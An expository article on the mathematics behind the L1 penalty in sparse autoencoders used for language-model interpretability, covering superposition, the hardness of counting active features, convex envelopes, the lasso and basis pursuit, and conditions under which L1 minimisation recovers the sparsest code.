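# The L1 norm as a convex stand-in for counting active features in sparse autoencoders

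## Active features and the cost of counting them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to decompose the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Its input is an activation vector, the list of $d$ numbers that one layer of the larger network produces for one piece of input (typically a single token of text). Its output approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. In good cases, each direction corresponds to something a person can name. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions Arabic text and citations in scientific papers among the early finds.

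Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines at detecting a concept named in advance or steering a model towards it. They argue that the autoencoders' real use is finding concepts nobody had specified beforehand.

Most of the mathematical difficulty comes from requiring that only a few directions be used. The obvious measure is the number of directions in use, but the standard training method minimises the sum of their weights instead. Statistics and signal processing made the same substitution decades earlier, because the count poses two separate difficulties.

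### More features than dimensions

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated properties of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) study earlier researchers' suggestion that this happens because a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. A feature here is a direction in the layer's $d$-dimensional space that the network uses, and an activation vector is the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength.

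At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions. If they can overlap slightly, the number of available directions grows exponentially with $d$. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

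A regular pentagon shows why superposition works best when most features are inactive. If five features are represented by directions pointing to its corners, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of about 0.31. One feature active at strength 1 therefore produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias before the ReLU can remove the 0.31 as well. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at strength 1, the false reading is 0.62, and a bias large enough to cancel it would also erase many genuine activations. Superposition thus causes little interference only while few features are active together. It also depends on the nonlinearity. In a larger test with 20 features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that a linear network kept just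 the five most important features, however sparse the data were.

These are synthetic features in very small networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Evidence from language models is less direct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on small open models from the Pythia family and scored each learned direction by how well its activity could be predicted from a short written description. The learned directions scored higher than individual neurons and directions from standard methods such as principal component analysis. This is consistent with superposition, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

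### One vector, infinitely many codes

Recovering more than $d$ features from a $d$-dimensional vector $x$ requires more than $d$ directions. These directions are the columns of a matrix $D$, called a dictionary. Each of its $n$ columns is an atom, the autoencoder's estimate of one feature. A code $a$ lists $n$ strengths, one per atom, such that $Da$ approximates $x$. A dictionary with $n$ greater than $d$ is overcomplete, and even when it is perfect, different codes can produce the same $Da$.

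Take two dimensions and three atoms, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, all of length 1. Let $x = (1.2, 1.6)$. The third atom at strength 2 gives $x$ exactly. So do the first two atoms at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. So does every blend of these two answers:

$$a = (1.2 - 0.6t,\; 1.6 - 0.8t,\; t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2.$$

The same thing happens at any size, because matching $x$ imposes only $d$ equations on $n$ unknowns. At least $n - d$ independent changes to the code therefore leave $Da$ the same. In Cunningham and colleagues' smaller model, activation vectors had 512 numbers, so a dictionary of 1,024 features would leave at least 512 such changes. A ReLU limits how large each change can be by requiring non-negative strengths, but the example shows that more than one code can still fit.

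Reconstruction error therefore does not distinguish between the codes, so the usual rule is to prefer the one with the fewest active atoms. One reason is that superposition works only if few features are active at once. Peng and colleagues express the same intuition in terms of data, noting that a whole corpus spans a great many concepts while one sentence contains very few. The rule still assumes that the network's own combination of features is also the shortest one available in the dictionary.

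The L0 of a code is the number of its non-zero entries, and its L1 is the sum of their absolute values. For the code $(0, 3, 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5)$, L0 is 3 and L1 is 5. Halving every entry leaves L0 at 3 but reduces L1 to 2.5. L0 is called a norm only by custom, because a true norm halves when the vector halves. The two measures behave quite differently along the family of codes that perfectly reconstruct $x = (1.2, 1.6)$.

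| $t$ | Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | (0.06, 0.08, 1.9) | 3 | 2.04 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 |

Both L1 and L0 are lowest at $t = 2$, where the code uses one atom. L1 falls steadily as $t$ approaches 2, while L0 first rises, then stays constant, and drops by two only at $t = 2$.

### The ReLU autoencoder

The standard architecture has two halves. An encoder turns $x$ into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, with the symbols adapted, the two steps are

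$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Da + b.$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b$ from the input, multiplies the result by an $n \times d$ matrix $W$, adds a bias $c$ with one entry per atom, and sets negative results to zero. Row $i$ of $W$ and entry $i$ of $c$ determine when atom $i$ becomes active and how strongly. The decoder multiplies these activations by the dictionary and adds $b$ back. Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler version without the offset. Its encoder matrix is the transpose of the dictionary, so it detects and rebuilds each feature with the same direction.

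Training minimises the penalised loss, averaged over a large sample of activation vectors:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a\rVert_1.$$

The first term of the loss is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code times a positive constant $\lambda$, which the researcher sets. A larger $\lambda$ makes the codes sparser but the reconstruction worse. Many papers, including Gao's and Cunningham's, leave out the factor of one half, so a coefficient $\alpha$ in their convention equals $2\lambda$ in this one. Gradient descent adjusts $W$, $c$, $D$ and $b$ together, but it changes the codes only indirectly, because the encoder computes them from $x$. Training also keeps every atom at unit length. Otherwise, doubling all the atoms and halving all the strengths would halve the L1 term without changing the reconstruction or making any code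 sparser.

The second term could use L0 instead of L1. The penalty would then be $\lambda$ times the number of active features, which is the quantity of interest.

### The search over supports

Suppose the right dictionary is already known, and the only task is to find the sparsest code for one vector. The support of a code is the set of atoms with non-zero strength. Once the support is fixed, finding the best strengths is a routine least-squares problem, so all the difficulty is in choosing the support.

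With $n = 100$ atoms and five of them active, the number of possible supports is

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520.$$

A computer that fits a million supports per second gets through these in about 75 seconds, but that produces the code for only one activation vector, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. The time also grows quickly with the size of the problem. Ten active atoms out of 100 give about 17 trillion supports, or 200 days of work at the same speed. With 32,768 atoms and 128 active, values that appear in Gao and colleagues' comparisons, there are roughly $10^{362}$ supports.

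*Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) proved that finding the code with the fewest non-zero entries within a given reconstruction error is NP-hard. The large number of candidate codes does not prove this by itself, because an algorithm might skip nearly all of them. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with input size, would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed answers can be checked quickly. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

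Gilbert, in *Algorithms for sparse analysis*, gives a short version of the argument, which starts from a puzzle already known to be this hard. Given a set of elements and a list of triples from it, is there a selection of triples that covers every element exactly once? Turn each triple into an atom with a 1 in the positions of its three elements and 0 elsewhere, and let $x$ consist entirely of ones. For six elements, the triples $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{3,4,5\}$ and $\{4,5,6\}$ become

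$$(1,1,1,0,0,0), \quad (0,0,1,1,1,0), \quad (0,0,0,1,1,1).$$

Two atoms have six non-zero entries between them, so they can fill all six positions of $x$ only if they do not overlap. A two-atom code for $x$ therefore exists exactly when two triples cover the set without overlap, as the first and third do here. A fast method for finding the sparsest code would solve the puzzle at any size. (These atoms have length $\sqrt{3}$, but rescaling them to unit length changes only the strengths and leaves the count alone.)

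The strengths in that construction are all 0 or 1, so forbidding negative strengths does not make the problem easier. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues use this observation in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* to extend the result to non-negative codes, the kind a ReLU produces. They also treat the version most like an autoencoder's loss, squared error plus a constant times the count. They found gaps in earlier hardness proofs for this version and gave a new proof, which covers constants below 1.5 when the squared error is multiplied by one half.

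NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all dictionaries and inputs, and Gilbert stresses that natural dictionaries are far from arbitrary. If the atoms are mutually perpendicular, the problem is easily solved by computing the overlap of $x$ with each atom and keeping the atoms with the largest overlaps. It becomes difficult as the atoms get closer in direction and the overlaps no longer indicate which atom is responsible. Natarajan also proves a guarantee for the greedy method, which adds one atom at a time. The number of atoms it uses is at most a bounded factor times the smallest number possible at half the permitted error, though that factor depends on the dictionary and can be large. Assuming P ≠ NP, the hardness theorem therefore rules out a fast method that always succeeds, but it doesn't establish how often the easier cases occur.

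The count is hard to search because it is not convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. The codes $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ each have one active atom, but the code halfway between them, $(1, 1)$, has two, so the line between their points dips below the graph. In the table above, the count likewise rises from 2 to 3 before it can fall to 1. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at an inferior answer. L1 is convex, and when strengths lie between −1 and 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count. With the dictionary fixed, the whole L1-penalised loss is convex in the code, and standard algorithms can minimise it without searching through supports.

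### A penalty with no slope

The second difficulty, which would remain even if the search were easy, is that L0 has no useful gradient. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to it. If an atom's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.4, or even to 0.001, the count stays the same. It changes only when the strength reaches exactly zero, where it drops by one. Its derivative is therefore zero at every non-zero strength and undefined at zero. If the autoencoder's loss included $\lambda$ times L0, the penalty would contribute nothing to any gradient, and training would proceed as if $\lambda$ were zero.

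The L1 penalty has a slope of $\lambda$ for every active atom, whatever its strength. It pushes an atom at 0.001 toward zero as hard as it pushes one at 3, until the strength reaches zero or the gradient of the reconstruction term balances the penalty.

Convexity solves the search problem and a non-zero slope solves the gradient problem, but a penalty can have one without the other. For example, gradient descent can use the sum of the square roots of the strengths, because it has a non-zero slope at every active atom, which gets steeper as the strength approaches zero. But this sum is not convex, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a proof that minimising squared error plus a penalty of this kind is also NP-hard.

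L1's slope carries over to autoencoder training more fully than its convexity does. The L1-penalized loss is convex in the codes when the dictionary is fixed, but training changes the dictionary and the encoder together, and the loss is not jointly convex in them and the codes. Swapping two atoms, along with their encoder rows and biases, leaves the loss unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped parameters makes the two atoms identical, which usually worsens the reconstruction. The encoder also computes each code in a single pass instead of solving the convex problem for that input, so the code may not be the best one. The slope still reaches the encoder's weights through every active atom at every training step.

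## Why the L1 norm replaced the count

Other penalties, such as the sum of the strengths each raised to the power 1.5, are also convex and have a non-zero slope. L1 differs from them in that it follows the count as closely as a convex function can, at least when the strengths have an upper limit, and in that minimising it makes many strengths exactly zero.

### The highest convex function below the count

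In symbols, a function $f$ is convex if, for any two codes $a$ and $b$ and any weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\theta a + (1-\theta) b) \le \theta f(a) + (1-\theta) f(b).$$

A convex function's value at an average of more than two codes is then also at most the average of its values at those codes. The convex envelope of a function over a region is the largest convex function that never exceeds the original function in that region.

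Start with a single atom whose strength $a$ lies between $-M$ and $M$. The count is 0 at $a = 0$ and 1 everywhere else. Let $g$ be any convex function that never exceeds the count, so that $g(0) \le 0$ and $g(M) \le 1$. A strength $a$ between 0 and $M$ is a weighted average of these two points, with weight $a/M$ on $M$ and the rest on 0. Convexity therefore gives

$$g(a) \le \frac{a}{M}\cdot 1 + \Big(1 - \frac{a}{M}\Big)\cdot 0 = \frac{a}{M}.$$

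The same argument on the negative side gives $g(a) \le |a|/M$ throughout the range. Since $|a|/M is convex and never exceeds the count in this range, it is the envelope. With $M = 4$, the envelope and the count both equal 1 at strength 4, but at strength 1 the envelope is 0.25 while the count is still 1.

For $n$ atoms, the region is a box in which every entry is at most $M$ in size. Take any code $a$ in the box and build a random code from it, choosing each entry independently. With probability $|a_i|/M$, entry $i$ becomes $M$ with the sign of $a_i$, and otherwise it becomes zero. With $M = 4$, the code $(2, 1)$ becomes $(4, 4)$ with probability 1/8, $(4, 0)$ with probability 3/8, $(0, 4)$ with probability 1/8 and $(0, 0)$ with probability 3/8. The average of these codes is $(2, 1)$, and their average number of active entries is 0.75, which is the L1 norm of $(2, 1)$ divided by 4. In general,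 the random codes average to $a$ and their average count is $\lVert a\rVert_1 / M$. A convex function $g$ that never exceeds the count on the box can therefore be no larger than $\lVert a\rVert_1/M$ at $a$. Since $\lVert a\rVert_1/M$ is itself convex and never exceeds the count, it is the convex envelope of the count on the box. The derivation is the same for the non-negative codes of a ReLU autoencoder.

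Without a limit on the strengths, the bound $g(a) \le \lVert a\rVert_1/M$ holds for every $M$, so $g(a) \le 0$. The envelope of the count on unbounded space is therefore the zero function, which is useless as a penalty. L1's link to the count thus depends on a maximum strength $M$ that does not appear in the training loss. Choosing $\lambda$ is equivalent to setting a penalty of $\lambda M$ per active atom and then replacing the count with its envelope. For example, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of 1 per active atom if strengths go up to 10, but only 0.2 if they go up to 2.

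The tightest convex function below the count also depends on the shape of the region. Bittar, Chancelier and De Lara (2021), in *Best Convex Lower Approximations of the l0 Pseudonorm on Unit Balls*, prove that L1 is the tightest norm below the count on the unit ball of every $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ of at least 1. On some of these balls, though, a convex function that is not a norm is tighter. For two atoms and the Euclidean unit disc, the convex envelope reaches 1 on the diamond where $|a_1| + |a_2| = 1$ and rises to 2 at the edge of the disc, except at the four points on the axes. L1 never exceeds 1.42 on the disc. *Hidden Convexity in the l0 Pseudonorm* (2019) shows that, in any number of dimensions, the count equals a convex function on the edge of the Euclidean unit ball, where every code has length 1.

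Being the best convex approximation does not make L1 a good one. For any non-zero code,

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_1}{M} = \lVert a\rVert_0 \times \frac{\text{mean strength of the active atoms}}{M},$$

where $\lVert a\rVert_0$ is the count. The approximation is exact when every active atom is at full strength, and it gets worse as the strengths fall below that. Let $M = 10$. One atom at strength 10 has a count of 1 and an envelope value of 1. Twenty atoms at strength 0.2 have a count of 20 and an envelope value of 0.4, fifty times too low, so L1 ranks the second code as the sparser one.

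Strengths vary a great deal in practice. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. One of their atoms responds to Arabic script, with a strength that ranges from barely above zero to more than 5. Giving each atom its own maximum $M_i$ would give a weighted penalty, the sum of $|a_i|/M_i$. This would correct for differences in general strength between atoms, but not for variation within one atom.

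The envelope argument also does not show that minimising L1 produces the sparsest code. It considers only the count, which is smallest for the zero code, and leaves out the requirement that the code reproduce $x$. Taking the envelope of the count and then adding this requirement is not the same as taking the envelope of the whole problem.

### Corners and exact zeros

The codes that reproduce $x$ exactly form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. In the earlier example with three atoms and $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, they form the line of points $(1.2 - 0.6t,\; 1.6 - 0.8t,\; t)$. The L1 ball of radius $r$ is the set of all codes whose L1 norm is at most $r$. As $r$ grows from zero, the ball first touches the line at the code with the smallest L1 norm.

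For three atoms, the L1 ball is an octahedron. Its six corners lie on the axes, where only one atom is active. Two atoms are active along its edges, and all three inside its faces. As the octahedron grows, it can first touch a line inside a face only if the line is parallel to that face. Otherwise, it first touches the line at an edge or a corner, so at least one entry is exactly zero. Here a corner touches the line at the code $(0, 0, 2)$ when $r = 2$.

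The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared strengths, has a round ball without corners. The ball touches the line where the radius is perpendicular to it, and that point has a zero entry only by coincidence. In the example, the sum of squares is $(2-t)^2 + t^2$, which is smallest at $t = 1$, where all three atoms are active.

| $t$ | Code | Sum of squares | L1 | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
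| 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 4 | 2.8 | 2.36 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 2 | 2.4 | 2.67 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |

The last column, the sum of square roots, uses a power below 1. As $p$ approaches zero, the sum of $|a_i|^p$ approaches the count, because any non-zero number raised to a tiny power is close to 1. The balls of these penalties curve inwards between spikes along the axes, which favours sparse codes even more strongly than the octahedron does. But these penalties are not convex. In the table, the sum of square roots rises before it falls, so the two-atom code at $t = 0$ is a local minimum, and a method that only moves downhill would stay there.

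L1 also produces exact zeros when the code only has to approximate $x$. The slope of a squared penalty approaches zero as a strength does, so even the slightest benefit to the reconstruction keeps an atom active. The L1 penalty has a kink at zero, so an atom stays at exactly zero unless its overlap with the reconstruction error exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value.

With more atoms, the geometry still limits how many need to be active. Suppose a code with the smallest possible L1 uses more than $d$ atoms. More than $d$ directions in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the strengths of these atoms can be changed without changing $Da$. L1 changes at a constant rate along this change until a strength reaches zero, so moving in at least one of the two directions does not increase it. Continuing in that direction until a strength reaches zero gives a code with the same L1 and at least one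 fewer active atom. Repeating the step gives an L1-minimal code with at most $d$ active atoms. For a layer with 512 dimensions, however, that still allows 512 active atoms, far more than hoped. Finding the sparsest code requires further conditions on the dictionary and the code, which the recovery theorems state.

### Basis pursuit and the lasso

Signal processing had the same trouble with overcomplete dictionaries long before interpretability did. By the early 1990s researchers had built large collections of waveforms, such as wavelets and chirplets, in which any signal had many decompositions. Chen and Donoho (1995), in *Examples of basis pursuit*, proposed taking the decomposition with the smallest L1 norm:

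$$\min_a \lVert a\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Da = x.$$

They supported basis pursuit with examples in which it gave sparser decompositions than existing methods. One of those methods, the method of frames, takes the decomposition with the smallest L2 norm, so it would return the three-atom code from the table. Theorems explaining when basis pursuit finds the sparsest decomposition came later.

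The absolute values in the L1 norm look awkward for an optimiser, but a standard device removes them. Write each strength as the difference of two non-negative numbers, $a_i = u_i - v_i$, and solve

$$\min_{u,\,v} \; \sum_i (u_i + v_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(u - v) = x, \quad u \ge 0, \; v \ge 0.$$

At the solution, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are never both positive, because subtracting the smaller from both would keep $a_i$ the same and lower the total. Their sum is therefore $|a_i|$. The objective and constraints are now linear, so the problem is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. If codes must be non-negative, as in a ReLU autoencoder, $v$ is unnecessary and the program minimises the sum of the strengths.

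Large problems were still hard to solve. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) decomposed signals of 8,192 samples using a dictionary of wavelet packets. The resulting program had 8,192 equations and 212,992 unknowns, two for each of the 106,496 atoms. The researchers said such problems could be solved only because of recent advances in interior-point methods, which approach the solution from inside the permitted region.

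Basis pursuit requires a perfect reconstruction, which makes little sense if $x$ contains noise. Tibshirani's lasso, published in 1996, relaxes this requirement. Its original setting was regression, where $x$ holds the outcomes to predict, the columns of $D$ are explanatory variables and $a$ holds their coefficients. Tibshirani wanted models that people could interpret, with only some of the variables in them. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, is stable but keeps every variable. Picking the best subset removes variables, but a small change in the data can lead to a very different subset. The lasso fits the data as well as possible within a fixed L1 budget $s$:

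$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert a\rVert_1 \le s.$$

The more common version moves the budget into the objective:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_1.$$

The lasso minimises the same penalised loss as a sparse autoencoder, but separately for each $x$ and with a known $D$. In signal processing it is also called basis pursuit denoising. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the solutions approach those of basis pursuit, provided an exact reconstruction exists. Once $\lambda$ is at least as large as the biggest overlap between $x$ and any atom, the solution is the zero code. For values of $\lambda$ between these extremes, each solution of the penalised version also solves the budget version with $s$ equal to that solution's L1 norm. This budget depends on $x$, so an autoencoder with a single $\lambda$ for all inputs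 does not give them all the same budget. The penalty also makes the non-zero strengths smaller than they should be, which is the "shrinkage" in the lasso's full name, least absolute shrinkage and selection operator.

### The Laplace prior

The penalised loss also has a probabilistic reading, which Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, set out in their review of methods for learning features. Suppose that nature draws each strength independently from a Laplace distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and then adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate of $Da$:

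$$p(a) = \prod_i \frac{\beta}{2}\, e^{-\beta |a_i|}, \qquad p(x \mid a) = \mathcal{N}(x;\, Da,\, \sigma^2 I).$$

The most probable code given $x$ maximises the product of the two. Taking the negative logarithm, dropping constants and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ turns this into minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da\rVert_2^2 + \sigma^2\beta\, \lVert a\rVert_1,$$

so $\lambda = \sigma^2\beta$. Because the average size of a strength under this prior is $1/\beta$, $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by that average. For non-negative codes, an exponential distribution plays the same role.

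The Laplace prior is a weaker reason for using L1 than it looks, because codes drawn from a Laplace distribution are not sparse. The probability that a draw is exactly zero is zero. Among 1,000 draws, only about 95 would have a magnitude below a tenth of the average, and the largest 100 would make up just a third of the total magnitude, whereas in a code with 100 active atoms out of 1,000 they would make up all of it.

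The zeros come from reporting the single most probable code. The average over all codes, weighted by their probability given $x$, would generally have no zero entries. Bengio and colleagues say they use the most probable code because they want features at exactly zero. They also cite Gribonval's objection that other Bayesian models are compatible with the same training objective, so using an L1 penalty does not require assuming a Laplace prior.

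Someone who believes that most features are absent from most inputs would choose a different prior. In spike-and-slab sparse coding, which Bengio and colleagues also describe, a binary variable determines whether each atom is active and a second variable sets its strength. If all strengths up to some maximum are equally likely, each additional active atom lowers the log-probability of a code by a fixed amount. The penalty is then proportional to the number of active atoms, so finding the best code again requires a search over supports.

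### From image patches to language models

Sparse coding, which finds a code for each input by optimisation and also learns the dictionary, originally used a different penalty. Olshausen and Field introduced the method in 1996 as a model of the early visual cortex. According to Bengio and colleagues, they penalised the sum of $\log(1 + a_i^2)$. This function lacks both properties now used to justify L1. It stops being convex once a strength exceeds 1, and its slope vanishes at zero, so it shrinks strengths without making them exactly zero. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues treated the L1 penalty as part of the standard definition of sparse coding.

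Researchers took longer to adopt L1 for autoencoders. The 2012 review lists several other ways they had made autoencoders sparse. Some pushed down the biases of the hidden units, some penalised the units' outputs directly, and others pulled each unit's average output towards a target such as 0.05. Such a target limits how active a unit is across many inputs, but not how many units are active on one input. A network could meet it with every unit fully on for the same 5% of inputs and off for the rest. Bengio and colleagues remarked that L1 would seem the most natural choice because of its use in sparse coding, but that few papers on sparse autoencoders used it. This is an argument from analogy, and they noted that a clear comparison of the penalties was still missing.

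Predictive sparse decomposition, a design from 2008, is closer to today's autoencoders. According to the review, its training loss adds together the reconstruction error, the L1 norm of a freely optimised code, and the squared distance between that code and the output of a fast encoder. The later autoencoders drop the free code and apply the L1 penalty to the encoder's output.

L1 autoencoders reached interpretability research in December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They chose an autoencoder with an L1 penalty because they considered it one of the simplest and most scalable of the many sparse coding algorithms. To test this method, they generated artificial activation vectors from twice as many random directions as there were dimensions.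 Only a few directions were active at a time, some were active more often than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained autoencoders on these vectors and compared each true direction with the most similar learned atom.

The atoms matched the true directions closely over almost a tenfold range of penalty coefficients, and also did so in dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The researchers had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the vectors well using the wrong directions, and they called the result a slight surprise. Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger coefficients, probably partly because the researchers had divided the L1 term by the number of atoms, a choice one of them later called "pretty silly". In June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the artificial-data result and mentioned further replications by Trenton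 Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. The evidence from a real network was much weaker. On a small six-layer language model, dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different atoms, and Conjecture could not tell whether it had found the right settings.

The interim report cites a theorem only to support a result that the experiments had already produced. The theorem, proved in a textbook by Wright and Ma, says that L1 minimisation can recover a sparse combination of true features. The following year, Cunningham and colleagues cite the same book for a broader claim, that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. The textbook proof assumes the dictionary of features is already known, but an autoencoder has to learn it. Their other support is the interim report's experiment, which did involve learning the dictionary, but on artificial data.

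Bricken and colleagues (October 2023) say only that they added the L1 penalty to encourage sparsity. They use compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, to explain why it's possible to extract more features than there are dimensions. Most of their argument concerns the autoencoder itself. They had tried several classic dictionary-learning methods and chose the autoencoder partly because it could handle 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", finding features in the activations that the language model itself cannot recover. A single encoder pass resembles the model's own layers, so it should recover roughly what they can. This may be a good reason to use a simple encoder, but it does not favour L1 over other penalties, since the same encoder could be trained with any of them.

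Bricken and colleagues also suspected that the L1 penalty could do harm. Their dictionaries contained hundreds of separate atoms for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. One possible explanation was that the penalty pushed too far towards sparsity, because one atom for "the" in a physics text is sparser than one atom for "the" plus another for physics. They thought it likely that the language model did represent such combinations separately, at least to some extent, and suggested trying other penalties. Penalizing the count instead would not remove this pressure. If the two separate atoms are perpendicular and both have strength 1, a single combined atom can replace them at strength 1.41, which reduces L1 from 2 to 1.41 and the count from 2 to 1.

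## When minimising L1 finds the sparsest code

The recovery theorems for L1 cover a simpler problem than autoencoder training. They assume that the dictionary $D$ is given and that an algorithm solves basis pursuit exactly for every input $x$, returning the code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces $x$. For this code to identify the features in $x$, the sparsest code must be unique and the L1 minimiser must be that code. A dictionary can guarantee that the sparsest code is unique even when minimising L1 gives a different one.

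### Uniqueness and the spark

Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active atoms, reproduce the same $x$. Their difference $h$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and satisfies $Dh = 0$, so the atoms at those entries are linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark is greater than $2k$, two such codes cannot exist, so any code with at most $k$ active atoms is the unique sparsest code for its $x$.

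Kutyniok (2012) also proves the converse in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*. If $2k$ atoms are linearly dependent, some weighted sum of them equals zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of this equation gives two different codes for the same vector, each with at most $k$ active atoms.

The earlier example had the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ in two dimensions. No two are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and only one-atom codes are sure to be unique. The vector $(1,1)$ has two non-negative codes with two active atoms, $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$.

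The spark can never exceed $d+1$, and a dictionary of randomly drawn atoms reaches that value with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 active atoms is then the unique sparsest one, so uniqueness is a mild requirement when the atoms are random. It is hard to check for a learned dictionary, because finding the spark requires a search through subsets of atoms (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes this task as NP-hard, but cites a theorem that would avoid the search. If an autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest strengths achieves perfect reconstruction, its dictionary has a spark above $2k$. Trained autoencoders leave some error, however. The spark is also of little use with noisy data, because two atoms with a cosine of 0.9999 count as independent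 even though slight noise would make them indistinguishable.

### The null space property

Take five atoms in four dimensions, all of length 1:

$$(-1,0,0,0),\quad (0,1,0,0),\quad (0,0,1,0),\quad (0,0,0,1),\quad (0.9,\,0.3,\,0.3,\,0.1).$$

Any four of the atoms are linearly independent, so the spark is 5 and every two-atom code is the unique sparsest code for its vector. Let $x = (0,3,3,1)$.

| Code | L0 | L1 |
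|---|---|---|
| (9, 0, 0, 0, 10) | 2 | 19 |
| (0, 3, 3, 1, 0) | 3 | 7 |

The two-atom code combines atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. They mostly cancel, so they need large strengths to produce a small vector. L1 minimisation therefore returns the three-atom code, which has the smaller L1 norm.

Whether this can happen depends on the null space of $D$, the set of all $h$ with $Dh = 0$. These are the changes to a code that leave the reconstruction the same. The dictionary has the null space property of order $k$ if, for every non-zero $h$ in the null space and every set $S$ of at most $k$ atoms,

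$$\sum_{i \in S} |h_i| < \sum_{i \notin S} |h_i|.$$

In other words, no $k$ entries of a null vector make up half or more of its L1 norm.

To see why this is enough, let $a$ be a code whose support $S$ has at most $k$ atoms, and let $b$ be any other code for the same $x$. Then $h = b - a$ is in the null space, and because $a$ is zero outside $S$,

$$\lVert b\rVert_1 = \sum_{i\in S}|a_i + h_i| + \sum_{i\notin S}|h_i| \;\ge\; \lVert a\rVert_1 - \sum_{i\in S}|h_i| + \sum_{i\notin S}|h_i| \;>\; \lVert a\rVert_1.$$

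The first inequality follows from the triangle inequality and the last from the null space property, so every other code has a larger L1 norm than $a$.

The condition is also necessary for L1 minimisation to recover every code with $k$ active atoms. *Analyzing Weighted ℓ1 Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Nonuniform Sparse Models* (2010) gives the following construction for a more general penalty. If a null vector breaks the inequality on a set $S$, its entries on $S$, with their signs reversed, form a code $a$. Its entries outside $S$ form another code for the same $x$, with an L1 norm no larger than that of $a$.

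The five-atom dictionary has a one-dimensional null space, spanned by $(0.9, -0.3, -0.3, -0.1, 1)$. Its two largest entries add up to 1.9 in size and the other three to 0.7, so the property fails at order 2. The three-atom dictionary in the plane has the null vector $(0.6, 0.8, -1)$. Its largest entry in size is smaller than the other two combined, so L1 recovers every one-atom code, including the $(0,0,2)$ of the earlier table. With unit-length atoms, L1 recovers one-atom codes in any dictionary without parallel atoms, because a unit vector cannot be a combination of others whose weights add up to less than 1 in size.

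The null space property of order $k$ also guarantees that an input has at most one code with $k$ or fewer non-zero entries. A null vector with at most $2k$ non-zero entries could be split into two parts of at most $k$ entries each, and the part with the larger L1 norm would break the inequality. The spark is therefore greater than $2k$.

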